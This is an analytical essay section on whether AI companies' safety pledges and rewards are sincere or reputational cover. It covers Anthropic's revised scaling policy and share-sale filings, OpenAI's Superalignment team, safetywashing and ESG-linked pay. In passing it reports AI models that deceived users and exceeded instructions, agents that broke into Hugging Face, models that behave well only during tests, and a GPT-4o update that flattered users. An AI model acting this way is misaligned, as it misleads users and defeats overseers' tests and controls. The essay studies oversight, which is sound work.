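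OpenAI lost weeks in a very competitive market by giving up a planned launch. However, a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company had strong commercial and legal reasons to avoid another embarrassment. If 60% of sincere companies and 30% of insincere ones would have shelved such a model, someone who started at even odds should become 67% confident that OpenAI is sincere, well short of the 89% in the earlier example.

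These guesses matter a great deal, and reasonable people will make different ones. A more informative case would be a company holding back a profitable model over a flaw that customers would never notice, such as a tendency to behave well only during tests. Almost the only reason to do that is concern about what the model might do later.

A company's failure to delay is also only weak evidence that it is insincere. A sincere company that thinks its competitors are reckless may believe the world is safer if it stays ahead of them. For this reason, the table includes the assumption that 60% of sincere companies wouldn't delay either. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company holds this belief or is using it as an excuse.

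### The revised Responsible Scaling Policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's strongest public signal was its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safety measures. The company made this promise in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The promise was potentially very expensive to keep, and it helped set Anthropic apart from its competitors.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the commitment to pause development unilaterally. Instead, Anthropic would consider a delay if it led the race and judged the risk of catastrophe significant. It also promised regular risk reports and a public plan for improving its safeguards, and separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

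Anthropic's reasons were that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models.

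Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told the magazine that without clear thresholds, danger might build up gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were harsher, calling weakened pause pledges a "moving goalpost" and recommending that Anthropic reverse its change. They made the same complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so the retreat didn't distinguish Anthropic from its main competitors.

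So8res (2026) makes a broader criticism in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. Leaders of AI companies admit that superintelligent machines might well destroy humanity, but justify building them by saying they can do it more safely than others. So8res replies that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that force companies to race. By this standard, an act that seems like a large sacrifice for an ordinary business may be far too small for a company that believes what its leaders say.

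Anthropic's reasons could all be sincere, and a company shouldn't keep a promise if it believes doing so would make the world more dangerous. But the reasons aren't new discoveries about a particular model. Anyone writing the policy in 2023 could have foreseen that competitors might not stop, so the original promise was either badly thought out or less firm than it looked. The episode also makes future promises less believable, including Anthropic's, because it showed that a company can withdraw a promise before keeping it requires a sacrifice.

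The current policy still contains rules that could require Anthropic to give something up. Sharma explains that the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment in a risk report and the resulting plans are adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This rule applies to the same argument that Anthropic used to drop its promise. It would be more convincing if the public knew whether either body had ever refused approval.

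Rijo reports that during the share sale, in the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. By 10 November it said it had met that threshold, based mainly on what it expected from future models. Companies selling shares have a legal reason to disclose serious risks, so an insincere company would probably have told investors the same thing.

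### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus is useful evidence about rewards because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in it. But not every statement of purpose in a prospectus carries that risk. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, as ABC News points out, but the words weren't legally binding, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning them.

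Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and its later amendments give the most detail about the pay of the company's leaders. The seven co-founders receive equal pay. Gerut reports that in 2026 Dario and Daniela Amodei each received options and about 2.9 million restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. At $83 a share, each person's units are worth around $244 million, or about 174 times their new annual salary of $1.4 million. The units pay out in quarterly instalments over several years.

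Gerut's account, like the earlier Reuters report, mentions no safety condition. Executive pay was Anthropic's best opportunity to offer a reward that passed all three tests, since the law required it to disclose the terms and the sums were very large. Microsoft and Boeing both changed executive or staff bonuses after their failures. Anthropic could reply that its founders don't need a bonus to care about safety, and that annual safety targets would create the problems BP had. But a condition that only withheld stock from executives who ignored warnings would avoid most of those problems.

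The amended filing also shows that Anthropic took a $2.0 billion charge in the third quarter for matching charitable donations. Without it, the quarter's $567 million operating loss would have been a profit of about $1.4 billion. The charge is a visible and expensive sign that the company wants its wealth to do some good. It is a weak sign that Anthropic would delay a dangerous model, because a company can give away shares while selling more AI. The co-founders' giving pledges, which aren't legally binding, have the same limitation.

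The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a better candidate for a costly signal, because Anthropic's founders and investors gave up some control to create it. Anthropic explains that being a public benefit corporation allows directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't give them an incentive to do so. The trust is meant to supply that incentive by choosing a majority of the board. Its trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, so the company has in effect applied to them the rule Scholl proposed for risk evaluators. Nothing suggests that it has applied the rule to the evaluators themselves.

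Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees' special shares give them a real say, but they could use it to weaken the trust, which is supposed to restrain the company. Most of them presumably own ordinary equity as well, so they would have a financial reason to weaken it if it blocked a profitable release.

Outside shareholders can do little to defend the trust. Sharma writes that to enforce its terms in court, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At the offering price, that stake would probably be worth tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity can also enforce the terms, but at least two of the three might be the ones breaking them.

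The final amendment before the sale, which Anthropic filed on 17 November, kept the same structure. It also described Anthropic as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, because the founders' entity has more than half of the general shareholder vote. Nasdaq doesn't require such companies to have an independent pay committee. Investors who want safety conditions on executive pay would therefore have to persuade the founders.

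Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly". So far, Anthropic's trust has passed the test of visibility and part of the test of reversibility. Nobody outside Anthropic knows of a case in which the trust forced the company to give up a large amount of money.

### Whether the AI Safety Index counts internal rewards

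Outsiders who don't have time to read a prospectus may rely on published grades. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, with seven experts as judges. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and Meta a D+.

No listed indicator covers pay, promotion or computing power for safety staff, but three are closely related. One, on risk governance, includes a "safety-oriented culture". The other two cover whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit and whether employees feel able to report concerns safely. A reviewer could consider internal rewards under any of these, but a company that doubled its safety staff's chance of promotion wouldn't automatically get a better grade.

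The Index does count some rewards for outsiders: one indicator covers bug bounties, and another covers support for external researchers through money, mentoring or access to models. This is sensible given the available evidence, since anyone can look up a bounty, but it gives companies a reason to spend money where graders can see it.

The institute acknowledges that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture, and that companies control most of the information it uses. It sent the nine companies a 35-question survey to fill some of the gaps, and five replied. The institute could easily add questions comparing the promotion rates and computing budgets of safety and capabilities teams, but honest answers would be harder to get because it can't independently check individual companies' claims.

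### What staff and recruits can see

All of this concerns people outside the company. Staff see much more, including whose experiments wait for chips, who gets promoted, and whether a manager who ignored a safety warning benefited from doing so. They may therefore learn a great deal from a reward that gives the public almost no information.

Suppose 80% of sincere companies and only 30% of insincere ones promote safety researchers as readily as capabilities researchers, year after year. An employee who starts at even odds and sees this should become 73% confident that the company is sincere. The public, which sees only an announcement that the company "values safety", should hardly change its mind. These numbers are again illustrative, but the employee has stronger evidence because announcing equal treatment takes little effort, while providing it means giving safety researchers scarce promotions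 and chips that could have gone to others.

Recruits are in between. They can ask current employees how the company behaves, and someone with offers from two teams can compare the pay directly. They can also ask for terms that matter to their work, such as a guaranteed supply of chips or the right to publish. If a company refuses to put its promises in an offer letter, that is useful information for the recruit, even if the company has good commercial reasons for refusing.

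This matters for safety as well as reputation, because if able researchers can recognise a sincere company, they can choose to work there, and insincere companies will find it harder to hire them. Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic suggests that some researchers choose this way. There seems to be no direct evidence on how much they judge a company's sincerity by its rewards rather than by its leaders, its research or what their friends say.

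Insiders aren't impartial judges either. People who joined because they believed in a company's mission may excuse behaviour that would worry a stranger, and equity gives them another reason to think well of the company. Some of the best-informed outsiders have become less convinced. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, is more divided. He says the company has sometimes acted well at substantial cost and has a relatively strong safety culture, but he still considers that culture inadequate.

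A company could tell outsiders more of what its staff know. Every year it could publish promotion rates and median pay for safety and capabilities researchers, along with each group's share of the chips, and let an embedded evaluator check the figures. Managers might then relabel capabilities work as safety work to improve the figures, so the evaluator would also need to examine a sample of projects. Anonymous staff surveys would also help inform outsiders if someone other than the company ran them and published the results even when they were bad.

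## How rewards for safety work can become reputational cover

A reward that outsiders can see, such as a prize or a well-publicised new team, can protect a company's reputation without changing what the company builds:

1. The company honours its safety staff, for example by announcing a new team and a large budget for it.
2. Outsiders credit the whole company, not only the people who do the work.
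3. Critics, customers and legislators worry less and demand less.
4. Executives decide on releases as they did before.

If release decisions became more cautious too, the company would have earned at least some of the credit.

### Decoupling

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described the underlying mechanism in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations need legitimacy as well as efficiency. Funders, regulators and the public expect a serious organisation to have certain departments, job titles and procedures, so organisations create these whether or not they help with the work.

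Those procedures can interfere with the work. A school that inspected every lesson might discover that some of its certified teachers taught badly, and would then have to act. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations avoid such conflicts by decoupling, which means keeping the official structure while the real work carries on separately. They set vague goals, avoid inspecting results, and assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

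Investors may reward a company for its official structure alone. In 1998 James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied large American companies that had announced plans to tie the chief executive's pay more closely to shareholders' long-term interests. Share prices tended to rise after the announcement, even at companies that never carried out the plan. The announcements also seemed to make more substantial reforms less likely.

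Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz found a similar effect on demands for regulation. In experiments published in 2019, they told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental measures. Fairly modest measures made all three groups less supportive of strict laws, especially when the whole industry took part. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with AI safety teams. The effect could be weaker for them, because some people who hear that a company employs staff to prevent human extinction will become more worried about its products.

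This can happen without anyone lying. A researcher can do excellent work, a manager can sincerely admire it, and a press officer can describe it accurately. The executive who approves the next release may honestly believe the team is taking care of safety. Meyer and Rowan thought such confidence helps decoupling last, because people who trust one another don't check.

### The charge of safetywashing

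Critics of AI companies call this safetywashing. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, a post on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of advanced AI. Scholl modelled it on "greenwashing" and gave the example of the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spends little on a two-acre butterfly reserve in California and many millions on advertisements about it. The post's AI example was a start-up that planned to train models to use every software interface and described this as the safest path to general intelligence. Scholl wasn't the first to use the word, since one commenter remembered hearing it often in 2018 among people working on AI ethics.

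Scholl accepted that greenwashing often does some good. Hotel notices that ask guests to reuse their towels probably save water, and some of the people who put them up care about the environment. But Scholl suspected that hotels would care less about waste if water were cheaper.

Lizka (2023) made a similar argument in *Beware safety-washing*, an Effective Altruism Forum post drafted before Lizka noticed Scholl's. Lizka defined safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company. The methods Lizka listed include setting up a safety team and featuring it in the media without giving it much power, and concentrating on whichever kind of safety is most convenient.

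Lizka worried that people would work for or invest in harmful companies because they misunderstood what the companies did. Safetywashing also weakens the incentive to improve, since a company that already has the public's approval gains less from improving. Researchers have since applied the term to individual papers and tests, as Ren and colleagues did with benchmarks that mostly measure capability.

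### Whether safety work at these companies does net harm

Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, went further and argued that a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic probably does more harm than good. Remmelt's post, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave four reasons:

- Safety methods can't keep up with the growing complexity of the models and their uses.
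- Safety research helps companies to sell their systems, and research on dangerous capabilities may inspire colleagues to build them.
- Competition pushes companies towards commercial work, and managers can order safety staff to do it.
- Looking serious about safety helps a company to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

The argument depends mostly on the last of these. In the comments, Remmelt distinguished between how safe AI systems are and how safe people think they are. AI companies need the public's tolerance to keep growing. If their researchers can do little to make such general systems safe but a lot to make them look safe, then the research mainly delays restrictions on AI, which Remmelt thinks would work better.

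Owen Cotton-Barratt, who replied at length, agreed that the conclusion would follow if the premise were true but doubted the premise. A simple model shows how much depends on it. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year. Its safety team reduces that chance by a fraction s. Regulation would halve it, and has a probability q of becoming law. The chance of a disaster is then

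1% × (1 − s) × (1 − 0.5q)

Suppose regulation has a 30% chance of passing if there is no safety team. The chance of a disaster is then 0.85%. A good team that removes a fifth of the danger lowers it to 0.8%, even if the team's reputation reduces the chance of regulation to zero. But a weak team that removes only a twentieth does net harm if its reputation lowers the chance of regulation below about 21%.

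Remmelt's argument is therefore a serious one against weak teams with good publicity, but much less convincing against teams that substantially reduce the danger. Cotton-Barratt was more hopeful that teams could do this. He thought imperfect methods might work for long enough to get AI systems to do important safety research themselves.

Cotton-Barratt also doubted that investors and regulators could tell a first-rate safety team from a mediocre one. If they can't, the best researchers would reduce actual safety by refusing to join but hardly affect the company's reputation, so the safety team would still provide cover. Remmelt conceded that this was a fair argument.

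Another commenter, Derek Shiller, listed benefits that don't depend on research results. Safety staff can watch what a company is doing, influence colleagues over lunch, leave a written record of warnings, and blow the whistle. Remmelt replied that whistleblowing was the crux, and that staff who weren't resisting yet might never do so. Later events support Shiller's view. Safety staff have publicly criticised OpenAI several times, although the 2026 dismissals show that communicating with outsiders can be risky.

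There is also evidence that company safety research changes products. In early 2025 Anthropic published research on filters trained to recognise attempts to get around a model's safeguards. That May it released Claude Opus 4 with such filters, to block help with making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Safety research can also make a company look more dangerous, as Cotton-Barratt had predicted teams that monitor capabilities would. In August 2026 OpenAI's own tests couldn't rule out that a model called Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk, and the company said so publicly.

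### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI warned in the announcement that such systems could lead to human extinction and admitted that it had no way to control them. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research roughly as well as a human, and then run it on vast numbers of chips. It also planned to train badly behaved models on purpose, to check that its methods would catch them.

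Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI urged machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch fields and join the team. It also pledged that, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had obtained by then would go to the problem, and people now remember the team for that pledge.

Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received the promised share. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it got far less than 20% in the company's quarterly budgets. Researchers at OpenAI could ask for extra chips between budgets, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team did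 publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but a source said the chip shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

The pledge was also too vague to enforce. Suppose OpenAI's computing power in July 2023 was 100 units. One source told Kahn that the pledge could mean 20 units a year for four years, or 5 a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Under the last reading, a team that had received 1 unit by its first anniversary could not have proved that OpenAI had broken its promise. Because the pledge was based on computing power in July 2023, the team's share would also shrink as the company's total grew. If that total doubled every year, 5 units would be 5% of it in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth.

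OpenAI also had not reserved the chips for this one team. It said in its announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. In the summer of 2024, after US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, Altman described it as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the company. That commitment is much easier to meet, because safety efforts could include filters and other safeguards for existing products.

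By then the team no longer existed. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments about chips. Five thought the shortage worsened after the attempt to remove Altman, while another said the team had suffered from it since the beginning.

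OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members to other research groups. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who had left, including another co-founder, John Schulman.

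Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and promised to keep raising the standard of safety work. They favoured rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical research on future ones. That strategy is defensible, but ten months earlier OpenAI had asked people to change careers to work on a different one.

The case fits most of the process by which a reward becomes cover. The company honoured the team in public, used the announcement to recruit, and then gave other work priority when chips were scarce. There is no good evidence on whether the announcement softened criticism or regulation. The sources were anonymous, some may have resented the refusals, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Demand for ChatGPT made chips scarce across the company, and its leaders may well have meant the pledge when they made it. Even a sincere promise can become cover,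 though, if the company keeps getting credit for it after it stops providing what it promised.

### What OpenAI has built since

| Announced | Arrangement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Preparedness team, to assess catastrophic risks | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026; OpenAI denies this |
| May 2024 | A safety and security committee of the board | In September 2024 OpenAI said the committee could delay releases |
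| September 2024 | Mission Alignment team | OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 |
| August 2026 | New monitoring of its riskiest AI work | It adds about 20% to the computing cost of that work |
| November 2026 | Assessors from four outside organisations | Short pilot projects |

The dispute over the Preparedness team is partly about what counts as a team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, explains that separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks within existing teams, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI says the team still exists because these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In the original article, Constantin objected that no single team now had an overall view of the risks. Either arrangement could work, but outsiders who had been reassured by the team's existence learned of the change from a newspaper.

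OpenAI did more than create a team in response to the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, while it strengthened its research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. In August it was holding back its largest planned training run and using smaller ones to test its safeguards. OpenAI promised not to charge customers for the extra monitoring.

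That 20% has little in common with the 20% of 2023. It is added to the computing power used by the work that OpenAI monitors. If that work used 30% of the company's chips, monitoring it would take chips equal to another 6% of the company's current total. The added computing power also goes to watching today's models rather than to long-term research on controlling much more capable ones.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to document their safety arrangements before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. The company described a full safety case, the kind used in aviation, as an aspiration. Still, unlike the Superalignment pledge, the 2026 measures affect what OpenAI trains and when. OpenAI adopted many of them after an embarrassing break-in, so outside pressure may deserve as much credit as its safety staff.

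### How companies value AI ethics staff

Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed about two dozen people responsible for AI ethics at technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). These companies had published principles and hired staff to apply them, but the interviewees said the policies often had little connection with what product teams did. Ali and colleagues call this decoupling.

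The staff faced three main obstacles. Product teams cared most about launch dates, so they saw ethical problems as delays. Companies rewarded progress on metrics, and ethical improvements are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships that staff relied on to persuade people. Raising a problem was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

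In an earlier study, published in 2021, Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people doing similar work. The interviewees commonly said their companies acted in response to bad publicity. If so, public praise for ethics or safety staff could weaken those staff by reducing the outside pressure that makes their managers listen.

Both studies are small and rely on what people said about their own jobs, and those who felt ignored may have been more willing to talk. Most of the interviewees worked on problems such as bias rather than catastrophic risk. Safety researchers at frontier AI companies are harder to replace and probably have more influence. But they also have to work around launch dates, and OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams repeatedly since 2023.

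### Executive pay tied to social goals

Safety-based pay for the executives who approve releases seems harder to fake than praise for researchers. Many companies outside AI already link executives' pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals, such as lower emissions or a more diverse workforce.

In 2022 Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita examined whether companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American firms, tied their chief executives' pay to ESG goals. Slightly more than half did so. The goals usually covered only a small part of what mattered to workers, communities or the environment, which creates a multitask problem. Most companies also disclosed too little for outsiders to judge whether executives had earned the money. Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the practice might benefit executives more than anyone it was supposed to help.

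Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett then checked how often executives met their goals at companies in the larger S&P 500 index. About 2% of the companies that reported results said their executives had missed all their ESG targets, compared with about 22% for all their financial targets. Some executives may have worked hard to meet the ESG targets, but it is more likely that many of the targets were easy.

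A target that almost everyone meets provides almost no incentive. Suppose $500,000 of an executive's $5 million bonus depends on safety. If a careful executive has a 99% chance of receiving that part and a careless one has a 95% chance, being careful is worth an extra $20,000 on average, or 0.4% of the full bonus. The company can still tell the public that a tenth of the bonus depends on safety.

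Other studies have found benefits. Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor (2019) found that American companies that adopted such pay went on to reduce emissions, produce more environmental inventions and increase in value. Shira Cohen and colleagues (2023), who studied companies in many countries, found better ESG results but no financial improvement. Companies may adopt these goals when they already plan to improve, so it is difficult to tell how much the pay contributed. These findings are compatible with Badawi and Bartlett's, because a few demanding schemes could produce real improvements while many others pay out for very little.

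These goals are also easy to drop. *AI as a Performance Metric*, by Batish and Gordon, reports that the clothing company Ralph Lauren planned to replace citizenship and sustainability measures in its executive bonuses with measures of progress in using AI. It also describes a drug company with a goal to "lead the data and AI revolution" in its field, which executives could claim to have met in almost any year. None of the paper's examples mentions AI safety.

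An AI company that ties executives' pay to safety should therefore publish the conditions in advance and later report how often executives failed to meet them. If they never fail, investors should ask whether the conditions are too easy.

### Praise as a standard that staff can use

Organizations sometimes end up following policies they adopted for show. In a study published in 2010, András Tilcsik described a government agency in a post-communist country that introduced formal budgeting rules as a façade. The people it hired to maintain the façade believed in the rules, and as these employees gained influence, the agency began to follow the rules. A company that sets up a safety team mainly for appearances may likewise hire people who take its purpose seriously, and some of them may become executives.

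Staff can also cite a company's public commitments when they object to its decisions. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, citing the company's motto, "Don't Be Evil". Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025, so staff may have to argue for the same commitment again.

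Even the failed Superalignment pledge was useful in this way, because it named a figure and so let staff tell a journalist that OpenAI had broken a promise. If the company had said only that it cared about safety, they could have complained only in general terms about a shortage of chips. Goldman (2024) quotes Leike's parting appeal to OpenAI's employees, in which he said they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed.

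But staff can hold a company to its promises only if they are free to speak. Kahn's sources were anonymous partly because OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. After Vox reported this, Altman said he was embarrassed, OpenAI had never used the clause, and it would change the paperwork. The clause would have been hard for him to defend while he was telling the public how much OpenAI valued its safety researchers.

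### Telling a reward from cover

Actions that require a company to give something up help outsiders judge whether it is sincere. They can judge whether a particular reward has become cover by looking at what happened to the people and work the company honoured.

| Question | Points to a real reward | Points to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Has a finding by the honoured staff changed a release? | The company delayed, altered or cancelled a model because of it | Every release went ahead as planned |
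| How precise is the promise? | It names an amount, a date and someone to check | Only the company can say what would count |
| What happens when chips are scarce? | The safety team keeps its share | Its requests wait or fail |
| Which work does the company celebrate? | Some of it embarrasses the company | All of it flatters the company |
| Do executives ever miss their safety targets? | Sometimes, and they lose money | Never |
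| How does the company use its safety record in politics? | It accepts outside checks as well | It argues that its own team makes them unnecessary |

Changed releases are the most useful sign that rewards for safety work are more than reputational cover, because a company that wanted only cover would leave its release decisions alone. In April 2025, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off in a planned update to GPT-4o. OpenAI released the update anyway because its measurements and user trials looked good, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered users excessively. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of poor results in alignment tests.

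One cancelled model could still be an exception. A record of how often safety staff asked for a delay and how often executives agreed would be more informative. If staff asked five times in 20 releases and executives agreed four times, the staff evidently have influence. If staff never asked, either the models were safe or staff had learned that asking was useless.

A company could make this record look better by discouraging staff from putting objections in writing. An outside assessor who is embedded in the company and can speak to staff in private would be more likely to learn of objections missing from the official count.
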